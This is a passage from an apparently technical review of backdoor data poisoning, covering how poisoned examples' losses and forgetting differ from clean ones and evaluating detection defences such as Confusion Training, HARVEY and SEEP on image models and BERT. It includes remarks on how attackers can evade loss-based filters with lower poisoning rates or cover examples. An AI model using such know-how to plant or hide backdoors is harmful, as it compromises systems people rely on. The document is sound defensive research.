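Wu and colleagues also plotted average losses for three attacks on CIFAR-10, varying the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. When the trigger was a blended image or stripes, the poisoned loss usually fell much faster than the clean loss, and it fell faster still with more poison or a stronger trigger. But with the patch trigger of *BadNets*, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, even though the finished model had a working backdoor. Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation caused this, because the patch is too small to survive it reliably. For example, a random crop can cut off a patch in the corner,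 leaving an image with a false label and no trigger.

Alex and colleagues used less poison, 1% of CIFAR-10 in most of their attacks, and found loss curves of several shapes. Gao and colleagues compared two backdoors that used the same white square as a trigger. Examples poisoned with the universal backdoor had a lower average loss than clean examples throughout training. The partial backdoor works only on a chosen source class, and the loss on its poisoned examples overlapped with the clean loss and was often higher.

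| Attack | Study | Average poisoned loss compared with clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 10% poisoned, no augmentation | Li and colleagues | Falls faster |
| Patch, with augmentation | Wu and colleagues | Falls more slowly |
| Patch, 1% poisoned, alongside other attacks | Alex and colleagues | Close to clean |
| Single pixel, 1% poisoned, alongside other attacks | Alex and colleagues | Higher throughout |
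| Frequency pattern, 1% poisoned, alongside other attacks | Alex and colleagues | Higher, then lower |
| White square, universal backdoor | Gao and colleagues | Lower throughout |
| White square, partial backdoor | Gao and colleagues | Tangled, often higher |

Augmentation cannot explain all the slow curves. Alex and colleagues switched it off on CIFAR-10 when they recorded losses for detection, but the loss on their patch images still closely followed the loss on clean images. Their poisoning rate was a tenth of the rate in the ABL experiment, which may account for the difference.

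An attack that the model learns slowly can still be effective. The single-pixel attack was weak, with a success rate of 35% when it ran alongside the others. But the frequency attack, which hides its trigger in the fine texture of the image, succeeded almost 100% of the time in the same run, even though it started with a higher loss than clean data.

### Two different curves for Narcissus

Narcissus is a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger so that it needs very few poisoned images. Alex and colleagues found that the average loss on its poisoned images was above the clean loss until epoch 10 and below it afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that it was always above the clean loss. Both poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images (0.05%), but they trained their models very differently.

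| | Alex and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Images per batch | 128 | 4 |
| Epochs plotted | 50 | 400 |
| Attack success rate without a defence | 75.6% | 98.0% |
| Poisoned loss compared with clean loss | Higher until epoch 10, then lower | Higher throughout |

Gao and colleagues' backdoor was the more effective of the two, but its poisoned examples kept the higher loss, so stronger attacks don't always have faster-falling losses.

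The batch size may be part of the reason. With 128 images per batch, the network makes 391 updates per epoch, and about one in 16 includes a poisoned image. With four images per batch, it makes 12,500 updates, and about one in 500 does. The additional clean updates in between could undo more of what the network has learned about the trigger. This is only a guess, since the network and the length of training also differ. Testing it would take runs that change one setting at a time.

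An average over 25 images is also sensitive to outliers. A single image with a loss of 5 adds 0.2 to the average, enough to lift it above the clean average late in training, when most clean losses are close to zero. The two averages could therefore differ because of a few images with high losses, even if most of the poisoned images behaved alike.

### Trigger strength, poisoning rate and natural content

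According to Alex and colleagues, some researchers regard triggers as the strongest features in the data, and so easy to learn, while others regard poisoned examples as hard to learn because they conflict with natural features. Both effects can occur in the same model.

The toy problem that Yue and Jha used for wrong labels shows how, if one adds a trigger to it. Clean inputs of the classes +1 and −1 again lie near opposite points at distance 1 from the origin. The attacker takes inputs from class −1, labels them +1, and adds a pattern of size $s$ in a direction unrelated to the natural difference between the classes. A share $\pi$ of the training set is poisoned. After one training step with a learning rate of 1, the natural content and the trigger contribute

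$$m = \tfrac12(1-2\pi), \qquad w = \tfrac12\,\pi s^2$$

to the model's score. For a clean example, the content supports the label, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. For a poisoned example, the content opposes the label and the trigger supports it, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{m-w})$. The poisoned loss is lower only if $w$ is more than twice $m$, because the trigger has to cancel the content and then match the confidence the model has on clean data.

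With a trigger of strength $s = 5$ and 10% of the data poisoned, the loss after one step is 0.36 on poisoned examples and 0.51 on clean ones. Poisoning only 1% of the data reverses the order, with a poisoned loss of 0.89 and a clean loss of 0.48. Weakening the trigger to $s = 3$ at the 10% rate also reverses it, with a poisoned loss of 0.67 and a clean loss of 0.51. Real networks are far more complicated, but Alex and colleagues saw the same reversal with poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, where random noise blended into images was easier to learn than clean data at high rates and harder at low ones.

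Poisoned examples that the model learns more slowly at first can catch up, because their gradients stay large after those of clean examples have shrunk. Their loss curves would then start above the clean curve and later cross it.

A clean-label poison has content that supports its label. In the toy problem, if that content is intact, the poison has a lower loss than a clean example as soon as the model learns anything about the trigger. If the attacker has made the content harder to recognise, the poison's loss starts higher and drops below the clean loss only when the trigger adds more support for the label than the content has lost. Narcissus may follow this second pattern in Alex and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test this explanation.

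Wu and colleagues measured gradients directly for an attack that blends a second image over the poisoned ones. One of their measures, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, records how far different examples agree about changing a parameter. If $g$ is the gradient that one example produces for that parameter, the ratio is

$$\frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g}.$$

Two examples with gradients of 0.9 and 1.1 have a ratio of 100. Two with gradients of −1 and 3 have the same mean but a ratio of 0.25.

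The ratio was much larger for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially in early epochs. Wu and colleagues think this is because all the poisoned images push the model towards one class, while clean images push it towards ten. The poisoned images also had larger gradients, which they attribute to the images coming from many classes but sharing a label.

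Each poisoned image therefore has a large gradient that points mostly in the same direction as the others, but their total effect depends on how many there are. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, and Wu and colleagues found that such a small group could not dominate the updates. Forgetting events depended similarly on the poisoning rate and the trigger strength.

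### Cover examples

A partial backdoor slows learning further because the trigger alone no longer determines the label. In one test, Gao and colleagues put the trigger on 500 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and labelled them "automobile". They also put it on 1,000 cover examples, images from other classes that kept their true labels. The trained model classified 96.5% of triggered airplanes as automobiles, but only 2.3% of triggered images from other classes.

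Suppose a model has learned to recognise the trigger but ignores everything else in the picture. Without the cover examples, it could give every triggered image a probability near 1 of being an automobile, and the poisoned loss would be close to zero. With them, there are 1,500 triggered images, of which about 610 are labelled "automobile", counting the cover examples that really are automobiles. The best the model can do is give each triggered image a probability of about 0.41 of being an automobile, which leaves a poisoned loss of 0.90.

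To lower the loss, the model has to learn the combined rule that an airplane with the trigger counts as an automobile. That requires recognising airplanes, which it learns to do from clean data. How fast it learns the backdoor therefore depends on how fast it learns the ordinary task. This fits the tangled curves that Gao and colleagues found. They also found that before the model converged, at around epoch 50, the loss varied more for partial-backdoor poisons than for universal ones, and that afterwards it varied less.

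### Early and late stages of training

A model may process poisoned examples differently from clean ones at several stages of training, and the first few epochs are not always the most revealing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked these differences using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They estimated it between the network's last hidden layer and the input image, and between that layer and the network's prediction, separately for clean classes and for the clean and poisoned examples in the target class.

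They divided training into four phases. In the early phase, the network takes in information quickly. In the transition phase, it retains the most information about the input. It then discards irrelevant detail in the compression phase and stabilizes in the final phase. The experiments used no data augmentation, and the poisoning rate was 10% for dirty-label attacks.

With a patch trigger, the network grouped the poisoned images into a separate cluster early in training. That cluster later split by image content, so the network had kept the original content along with the trigger. By the end of training, the information about the network's predictions was similar for poisoned and clean images. When the attacker instead blended a second image over the whole original, the network also separated the poisoned images early, but then discarded nearly everything about them except the trigger.

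However, poisoned images from WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, stayed mixed with clean ones during early training and separated only in the compression phase. Those from the label-consistent attack were scattered at first and gradually merged into the target class.

Liu and colleagues then cut the poisoning rate to 1% for the dirty-label attacks, and from 25% to 10% of the target class for the label-consistent one. At these rates, the network retained nearly the same amount of information about the target class as about other classes. A defender who looked only at class averages would see little sign of the attack, even if the poisoned images still behaved unusually.

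These measurements do not translate directly into losses, because two groups of images can have the same loss while the network retains different amounts of information about them. The estimates also require random noise inside the network, although halving that noise did not change the main patterns. The WaNet result matters most for detection because it suggests that a defender who records only the first few epochs can miss differences that appear later.

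### Average curves and individual examples

Nearly all the curves above are averages over a whole group, which a defender cannot compute without already knowing which examples are poisoned. A filter has to classify each example separately, and a clear gap between two averages doesn't guarantee that it can do so accurately.

Individual poisoned and clean losses can overlap even when the average poisoned loss falls faster. In the ABL experiment without local gradient ascent, the average poisoned loss had fallen much faster than the clean average, but most of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were clean. That group contained 130 of the 5,000 poisoned images and 370 of the 45,000 clean ones, so a poisoned image was about three times as likely as a clean one to be in it. Gao and colleagues also found that individual loss curves overlapped with a universal backdoor, although the average poisoned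 loss stayed below the clean average.

Low loss alone doesn't reliably identify poisoned images, mainly because the model also learns easy clean images quickly. If 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and the model quickly learns all the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones, only about 17% of the low-loss group is poisoned.

Poisoned examples can also be separable from clean ones when the two groups' average curves are similar. In Alex and colleagues' run with several attacks, the patch images had an average curve close to the clean one, but a filter that compared each image's whole curve removed enough of them to stop the attack. However, the filter discarded 40% of the training set.

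Low loss early in training therefore helps detect some attacks but not others. Alex and colleagues tested this with a modified version of ABL that removed the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, seven attacks tested separately succeeded 81% of the time on average with this defence and 79% with no defence. On traffic signs, it cut the patch attack's success rate from 90% to 2% and the frequency attack's from nearly 100% to 9%, but two attacks that blended patterns into the images still succeeded more than 98% of the time.

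An attacker who expects such a filter can poison fewer images or add cover examples. Either change tends to raise the poisoned images' early loss.

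## Are poisoned examples forgotten more often than clean ones?

Whether poisoned examples are forgotten more often than clean ones depends on the attack. In ordinary training, a model forgets poisoned examples less often if the trigger is strong and many training images carry it. If the trigger is weak or there is little poison, the model can forget them more often. The forgetting count is therefore a poor filter on its own. Forgetting is more useful when a defender changes the training so that the model loses what it learned from clean data but keeps the backdoor.

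### Counts from ordinary training

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) counted the forgetting events of each poisoned image while training VGG-16, a 2014 image network, for 60 epochs. The training set contained the 50,000 clean images of CIFAR-10 and 2,500 poisoned images, each of which had a second picture blended faintly over it and carried the label of the target class. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice.

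They did not count forgetting events for the clean images. In the nearest comparison, by Toneva and colleagues, a network learned about 31% of CIFAR-10's clean images and never forgot them. The comparison suggests that a model forgets blended-trigger poisons less often than clean images, but Toneva and colleagues used a different network and trained it for longer, which gave it more chances to forget.

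Wu and colleagues compared poisoned and clean images within the same training runs. At each epoch, they calculated a forgetting ratio, the share of each group that the network forgot between that epoch and the next. They used a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 and varied its strength and the poisoning rate. The ratio for poisoned images fell as either increased, but it dropped below the ratio for clean images only when both were high enough.

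The previous section's toy problem with a trigger shows why poisoned examples can be forgotten either more or less often than clean ones. After one training step with 10% of the data poisoned, a clean example scores 0.40 for its label, and any score above zero counts as correct. A poisoned example scores 0.85 with a trigger of strength 5, but only 0.05 with a trigger of strength 3. Later updates move these scores up and down. A drop of 0.1 would make the model forget only the weakly triggered example, while a drop of 0.5 would also make it forget the clean example, but not the strongly triggered one.

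If the poisoning rate is 1%, the strength-5 example has a score of −0.37 after the first step. The model has not learned the example yet, so it cannot forget it. A poisoned example can therefore have a low forgetting count because the model learned it firmly or hardly learned it at all.

Xia and colleagues also found that adding more poisoned images mainly increased the number that the network never forgot, while the number it forgot more than once stayed about the same. They think the extra examples made the trigger so easy to learn that differences between individual poisoned images no longer showed.

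### Short training runs

Forgetting counts are even less informative when training is short. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured them for a model that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. They tested five kinds of trigger, each with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. The model forgot no poisoned example three or more times, and it forgot at most 4.8% of them twice. When the trigger was a renamed identifier, such as a function with an unusual name, the model never forgot 96.4% of the poisoned examples.

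Lee and colleagues attribute this to short training. They started from a model already trained on a large amount of code, and adapting it to the new task took only three to five epochs. Higher counts were in fact impossible. A model has to relearn an example before it can forget it again, so with one check per epoch, $E$ epochs allow at most $E/2$ forgetting events, rounded down. Five epochs allow two, and the 60 epochs of the CIFAR-10 experiment allow 30. The more informative result is that so few examples reached even two.

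A defender who fine-tunes a pretrained model in this way would count zero or one forgetting events for almost every poisoned example. Checking several times per epoch would allow higher counts, but might not separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

### Which poisoned examples keep the backdoor working

The examples that a model never forgets also seem to matter least to the attack. Xia and colleagues removed increasing shares of their poisoned images and measured the attack success rate each time. When they chose the images at random, the attack weakened from the start. When they removed the least forgotten images first, the outcome depended on how far they went:

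| Share of poisoned images removed | Images removed | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | Never forgotten | Barely weaker |
| 40% to 60% | Never forgotten | Somewhat weaker |
| Above 60% | Increasingly, images the network had forgotten | Weakens quickly |

Xia and colleagues conclude that forgettable poisoned images contribute more to the backdoor. This parallels earlier findings on clean data, where hard or often forgotten examples do more to determine the boundary between classes. In the middle row, however, the attack probably weakened simply because few poisoned images of any kind were left. All the images removed up to that point have a forgetting count of zero, so the count cannot rank them.

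A defender might flag every example that the model never forgets, on the reasoning that triggers are easy to learn. In the experiment of Xia and colleagues, this filter would catch about 1,650 of the 2,500 poisoned images. It would miss the roughly 850 forgettable ones, stopping at the point where removing more poisoned images starts to weaken the attack quickly.

The filter would also discard a lot of clean data. If the network never forgets 31% of the clean images, as in the experiment of Toneva and colleagues, the filter flags about 15,600 of them. Its precision is then below 10%, compared with 5% for flagging images at random. These figures combine two different training runs, so they are only a rough guide.

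Flagging the most forgotten examples instead would target the more influential poisoned images. But a filter that flagged everything forgotten at least twice would find only 16.9% of the poisoned images in this dataset, and it would also flag clean images that are unusual, blurred or mislabelled.

### Making a model forget its clean data

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should use their control over training to force a backdoored model to treat poisoned examples differently from clean ones, rather than wait for a difference to appear. Their method, Confusion Training, destroys what a model has learned about clean data and then checks which training examples the model still gets right.

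The defender needs a small set of trusted clean inputs, 2,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. The basic procedure is as follows.

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way. It will learn both the ordinary task and any backdoor.
2. Draw a batch from the suspect dataset with its given labels, and a second batch from the trusted images. Assign each trusted image a random wrong label.
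3. Update the network once to lower the combined loss
$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda},$$
where $\ell_{\text{confusion}}$ is the loss on the wrongly labelled trusted images. The weight $\lambda - 1$ is larger than 1, so the wrong labels count for more than the suspect data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, with new wrong labels each time.
5. Flag every example in the suspect dataset whose given label the network still predicts.

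Step 5 reverses the rule for finding label noise by treating a correct prediction as suspicious. The network has been trained on trusted birds labelled as trucks, frogs and ships, so it no longer associates a bird's appearance with the label "bird". None of the trusted images carries the trigger, so the confusion batch has no examples that would weaken the link between the trigger and the target class.

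The wrong labels have to keep changing because a large network could memorise a fixed set of them while also fitting the suspect data, and step 5 would then flag everything. Excluding the true label also helps. With completely random labels, a network with ten classes would still be right on about 10% of clean images by chance, and training it away from the true label lowers that share.

The trusted images can be unlabeled. Qi and colleagues decide which label to exclude by using the predictions of the network from step 1, which is usually accurate on clean images.

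In the toy problem, Confusion Training lowers the natural content's contribution, $m$, but doesn't change the trigger's contribution, $w$. With the weaker trigger, $m$ starts at 0.40 and $w$ at 0.45. If confusion pushes $m$ down to −0.40, a clean example's score falls from 0.40 to −0.40, and the model gets it wrong. A dirty-label poison has content that opposes its label, so its score is $w - m$, which rises from 0.05 to 0.85 as confusion removes the main obstacle to fitting it. A clean-label poison's score is $m + w$, which falls from 0.85 to 0.05. The model still fits it, but only as long as the trigger outweighs the confused content.

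The full method repeats the procedure for several rounds, each time keeping only the examples with the lowest loss as the suspect data for the next round. Because the network still fits most of the poisoned examples, their share of the suspect data keeps growing, which strengthens the backdoor and further weakens what the network learns from clean data. Finally, the method uses statistical clustering to identify classes that are likely to be the attacker's target, and it flags examples only in those classes.

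### The analysis for a linear model

Qi and colleagues support the method with a proof sketch for a much simpler model. The two classes are −1 and +1, and the attacker's target is +1. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers with random noise of variance 1. Class −1 inputs have $\mu$ added to one block of $k$ numbers, and class +1 inputs have it added to a different block. The trigger adds $\nu$ to a third block. The model predicts the sign of the score $\theta^T x$.

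The analysis assumes that the number of dimensions $d$ is very large, at least on the order of the square of the number of training examples. A linear model can then almost certainly fit the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, and training starts from a model that already does. Because there are only two classes, assigning a wrong label to a trusted example means flipping its label.

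With the exponential loss $e^{-y\theta^T x}$ and a small learning rate $\eta$, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i e^{-y_i \theta^T x_i}\, y_i x_i .$$

Every example therefore moves $\theta$ in the direction $y_i x_i$, with more weight when its loss is higher. After many updates, $\theta$ is the starting model plus a weighted sum of these terms. Let $A$ be the total weight gained by correctly labelled class −1 examples, $\bar A$ the weight gained by trusted class −1 examples with flipped labels, and $P$ the weight gained by poisoned examples, which have class −1 content and the label +1.

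For a clean class −1 example, the score in favour of its given label is then, apart from noise,

$$S_{\text{clean}} = S_0 + k\mu^2\,(A - \bar A - P),$$

and for a poisoned example it is

$$S_{\text{poison}} = S_0' + k\mu^2\,(\bar A + P - A) + k\nu^2 P,$$

where $S_0$ and $S_0'$ are the scores at the start. Qi and colleagues assume that $A$ and $\bar A$ roughly cancel, because the two groups of inputs come from the same distribution. The clean score then falls by $k\mu^2 P$, while the poisoned score rises by $k(\mu^2 + \nu^2)P$.

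They conclude that at some point in training, flagging correct predictions has a detection rate of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ and a false positive rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The error $\varepsilon$ is on the order of $e^{-k\mu^2 P/d}$, so it shrinks as the poisoned examples gain weight, and the guarantee is weaker when there is little poison.

The sketch has two gaps. It drops the starting score $S_0$ from the final bound on false positives, even though this score is positive and the confusion must outweigh it before the model forgets anything. It also covers only clean examples of class −1. For clean examples of the target class, the poison term disappears because poisoned inputs do not contain the pattern of class +1. If the correct and flipped labels also cancel for these examples, the model never forgets them and the filter flags them all, although they are the clean examples a defender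 most needs to tell apart from the poison.

In practice, the confusion batch carries a larger weight than the suspect data, so its flipped labels should outweigh the correct ones instead of cancelling them. That would close the second gap, but the analysis does not include this weighting. Qi and colleagues say that the result gives no guarantee for deep networks, so the support for the method is experimental.

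### How well Confusion Training detects poison

Qi and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18, a small image network, against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on German traffic signs. They used low poisoning rates, mostly 0.3% (150 images) on CIFAR-10. In every test, the method caught at least 94% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time.

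The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 attacks, with 2,000 and with 250 trusted images. The precision follows from the other figures.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate (2,000) | False positive rate (2,000) | Precision (2,000) | Detection rate (250) | False positive rate (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 23% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Label-consistent | 0.3% | 100% | 0.7% | 30% | 100% | 13.7% |
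| Faint stripes, clean-label | 2% | 100% | 0.3% | 87% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Image warping | 5% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 94% | 95.6% | 10.8% |
| Partial backdoor | 0.3% | 100% | 1.5% | 17% | 100% | 16.8% |
| Blended image with cover examples | 0.3% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 8% | 92.7% | 21.4% |

The partial backdoor is a good test because its cover examples slow down the learning of the trigger, which defeats methods that look for fast-falling losses. In the same experiments, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Anti-Backdoor Learning, compared with 1.2% against Confusion Training. Confusion Training works despite the cover examples because it only requires the network to fit the poison eventually.

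The number of trusted images mainly affects the false positives. With only 250, the confusion batch represents the clean data less well, so the network still classifies many clean images correctly, which produces false positives. Even with up to a fifth of the training data removed, the retrained networks had an accuracy above 91%, compared with about 94% without a defence. The lowest detection rate in this setting was 84%, for a patch attack with cover examples.

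The method also worked on larger and very different datasets. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and a poisoning rate of 1%, it found at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks and flagged about 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that harder ordinary tasks are harder for a network to retain during confusion. On a dataset of 600,000 Windows programs, some of them malware, the method detected more than 99% of the poison, with a false positive rate of 3%.

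Two attacks were harder to detect. In one, the trigger shifts every class to the next, so the network has to recognise the original class before it can give the attacker's output. Confusion Training found 86.6% of this poison. The other attack uses image rotation as its trigger, with no foreign pattern added, and Confusion Training found 83.6% of its poison. After retraining, the attacks still succeeded only 6% and 7% of the time. But both results suggest that making a backdoor depend on ordinary content, or resemble it, makes it harder to detect.

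The results also depend on the network. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 often failed, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them. A defender can still clean the data with a suitable small network and then train any model on what remains. Qi and colleagues did this on ImageNet with a much larger vision transformer, and the attacks they had removed never succeeded.

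### Forgetting during training on a second half

An earlier method causes forgetting without using false labels. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), Maini and colleagues randomly split a dataset in two. They train a network on the first part until it has learned the examples, then continue training on the second part alone. For each example in the first part, they record the epoch after which the network no longer classifies it correctly, if there is one.

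They found that networks forget mislabelled examples quickly and rare but correctly labelled examples more slowly. Networks first learn both groups late, so the order of learning does not separate them well. The rate of forgetting differs in the second stage, when the network trains on new data, because that data contradicts the wrong labels. If the network has memorised one cat as a "dog", training on thousands of other cats will soon undo that.

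Backdoors are different because a random split puts about half of the poisoned examples in the second part. Training on that part keeps reinforcing the trigger, so the network is unlikely to forget the poisoned examples in the first part. The method should therefore work for randomly flipped labels but fail for most backdoors.

A defender could avoid this by using trusted clean data for the second stage. In the toy problem, training on clean data raises $m$, so the score of a dirty-label poison, $w - m$, falls. The model forgets the poison once $m$ exceeds $w$, which happens soon if the trigger is weak and may never happen if it is strong. The score of a clean-label poison is $m + w$, which only rises, so the model would not forget it. Confusion Training lowers $m$ instead, which is why the model can forget the clean examples while retaining the poison.

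### Concentrating the poison without trusted data

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) also train a model to keep the backdoor and lose the ordinary task, but without trusted data. Their method, HARVEY, starts from the examples that look most like poison and retrains on them repeatedly.

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Mark the half with the lowest loss as suspicious and the other half as clean.
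2. Train a second network for ten epochs on the suspicious examples. It starts from scratch in the first round, and each later round continues from where the last one left it. This step uses the local gradient ascent of Anti-Backdoor Learning to keep the network from memorising the clean examples among them.
3. For one epoch, raise the loss on the examples marked as clean, wherever the network still classifies them correctly. This is called unlearning.
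4. Score the entire dataset again. Mark an example as suspicious if the network gives its label a probability above 0.5, and use the half of these with the lowest loss for the next round.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same network, for 20 rounds in total.
6. Rescore the suspicious examples with the network saved after the first round. Return those with a high loss to the clean set, discard the rest, and train the final model.

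If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and all the poison falls in the half with the lowest loss, that half is 20% poisoned. Retraining on it makes the backdoor stronger relative to the ordinary task, which makes the next split more accurate.

Step 6 is needed because a network trained mostly on poison very readily gives the target class a high probability, so clean images of that class also end up with low losses. The network from the first round retains some of what it learned about the ordinary task and can separate these clean images from the poison. Clean images of the target class also cause trouble in the linear analysis of Confusion Training.

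Zhao and Wressnegger score examples with reverse cross-entropy instead of the usual loss. For an example with label probability $p$, it equals $C(1 - p)$, where $C$ is a constant. They report that it separates poisoned from clean examples more clearly than cross-entropy does. But both losses fall as $p$ rises, so they rank examples in the same order. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is its fixed range, which means that a threshold of $C/2$ always corresponds to $p = 0.5$. Their comparison used a threshold of 5 for cross-entropy, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%. A filter with that threshold marks as poison nearly every image whose label the network finds even remotely plausible, which would explain why it discarded too many clean images.

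The tests of HARVEY covered six attacks, including one clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it found between 98.5% and 100% of the poison. Its precision was between 56% and 75%, so it also discarded roughly 3% to 9% of the clean images. The final models were about as accurate as undefended ones, and every attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the detection rate was at least 99% and the precision was usually above 89%. The whole process took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

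Removing the unlearning step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 93% to between 81% and 88%, depending on the attack, because the network kept fitting clean examples and the filter discarded them. It also raised the success rate of the image-warping attack from 1% to 8%.

The dirty-label attacks in these results used a poisoning rate of 10%, and the clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.3%, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A low rate makes HARVEY's first rounds harder. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, even a first split that puts all of them in the low-loss half raises the poisoned share only from 0.3% to 0.6%, so the new network trains almost entirely on easy clean images. If the initial network has barely learned the trigger after 20 epochs, the split also marks many poisoned examples as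 clean, and the unlearning step then works against the backdoor the method is trying to strengthen.

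## Where do poisoned examples fall on a dataset map?

When a text classifier learns a strong trigger, most of the poisoned examples fall at the top of the dataset map, where the model has high confidence in their labels. Most clean examples fall there too, so a defender can rarely separate the two groups by their position on the map. But the examples at the very top can serve as a starting point for finding other poisoned examples.

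### Poison among the easy examples

In *SEEP*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on a poisoned version of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A fifth of the examples carried a rare-word trigger. Most of these poisoned examples had high confidence, but many shared a region of the map with clean examples. *Confidence Matters* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, similarly reports that the average confidence of poisoned images rises well above that of clean images as the poisoning rate grows.

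Ordinary data is mostly easy to learn, which causes the same difficulty here as it does for filters based on low loss. Swayamdipta and colleagues found the vast majority of SNLI's examples in the easy-to-learn region. If that region held 90% of the poisoned examples and 60% of the clean ones, only 27% of its examples would be poisoned, even at a poisoning rate of 20%.

### The inverse-confidence score

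To spread out the crowded top of the map, He and colleagues replace confidence with the mean of an inverse probability:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{1 - p_e(y_i \mid x_i)} .$$

A probability of 0.99 contributes 100 to this mean, and a probability of 0.999 contributes 1,000. On an ordinary dataset map, the two would differ by 0.009.

Within a single epoch, the new score ranks examples in exactly the same order as the probability does. The order can change only because the score averages over epochs, and the average gives far more weight to the epochs in which the model is nearly certain. Three invented examples show the effect:

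| Example | Probability of the given label | Confidence | Inverse confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.987 | 83 |
| Poisoned, learned in the second epoch | 0.60, 0.998, 0.999 | 0.866 | 501 |
| Nearly certain once | 0.50, 0.50, 0.9999 | 0.667 | 3,335 |

Ordinary confidence ranks the clean example above the poisoned one because the model was slow to learn the trigger. Inverse confidence reverses that order, but it ranks the third example above both because of one epoch. The third example would also outrank an example with a probability of 0.999 in every epoch, which scores 1,000. If a probability rounds to exactly 1 in floating-point arithmetic, the score is infinite, so implementations need a cap.

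### From seeds to the rest of the poison

In a preliminary test with the rare-word trigger on SST-2, the top 5% of examples by score were typically poisoned, but a larger cutoff also included clean ones. With a fifth of the data poisoned, the top 5% can contain at most a quarter of the poisoned examples. SEEP therefore uses the score only to choose a few "seeds", and finds the other poisoned examples by how similar their representations inside the network are to those of the seeds.

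1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data and compute every example's inverse confidence.
2. Take the top 1% as seeds. On SST-2, that is about 670 of 67,349 examples.
3. Represent each training example by its values in the model's last hidden layer after the final epoch.
4. Fit a kernel density estimate to the seeds. This is a function that is high close to many seeds and low far from them.
5. For each flagged example, starting with the seeds, find the five nearest unflagged examples by straight-line distance, and flag them too.
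6. Compute the average density of the newly flagged examples. If it is at least $10^{-8}$, repeat step 5 with the enlarged set. Otherwise stop, discard everything flagged, and train a new model on the rest.

If $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the representations of the seeds, the density at a point $z$ in $d$ dimensions is

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

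where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the influence of a seed fades with distance.

The density threshold of $10^{-8}$ makes sense only for representations compressed to about 20 dimensions or fewer, a step missing from the published description. In BERT's uncompressed hidden layer, which has 768 dimensions, the density can never exceed about $10^{-306}$ with the default bandwidth of 1 that He and colleagues report using, so the search would stop immediately. The published pseudocode also adds each new batch to the flagged set before checking its density, so the batch that fails the check is still discarded.

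Almost all the seeds need to be poisoned because errors multiply. One clean seed can bring in five neighbours in the first round. Those six examples can bring in 30 more in the second round and 180 in the third, although in practice many of them will share neighbours. Clean seeds also weaken the stopping rule. The density estimate counts the area around every seed as poisoned, so the density is still high when the search reaches clean data around a clean seed, and the search continues.

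The hidden layer would be hard to use without seeds. In the rare-word test, it contained two groups of outliers. A method that only clustered the representations missed between 14% and 100% of the poisoned examples across all the experiments, and an average of 99.9% on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics.

### Tests on four text datasets

He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on each of four datasets: SST-2, AG News, OLID (tweets labelled offensive or not) and QNLI (question-sentence pairs labelled by whether the sentence answers the question). They used four attacks. The first inserts rare strings such as "tq", and the second inserts a fixed sentence such as "I watched this movie". The third, a syntactic attack, paraphrases the text into an unusual sentence structure that begins with a subordinate clause. The fourth swaps words for learned substitutes,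 turning "hits its mark" into "touches its mark" in one review.

The stated main poisoning rate is 20%. For OLID and AG News, however, the number of examples SEEP removed and its error rates together imply a rate of about 11%.

The table averages results over the four attacks. The last column is the attack success rate for a model trained on clean data. It is above zero because some of that model's mistakes on triggered text happen to match the attacker's target.

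| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SEEP | Attack success, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| OLID | 98.3% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
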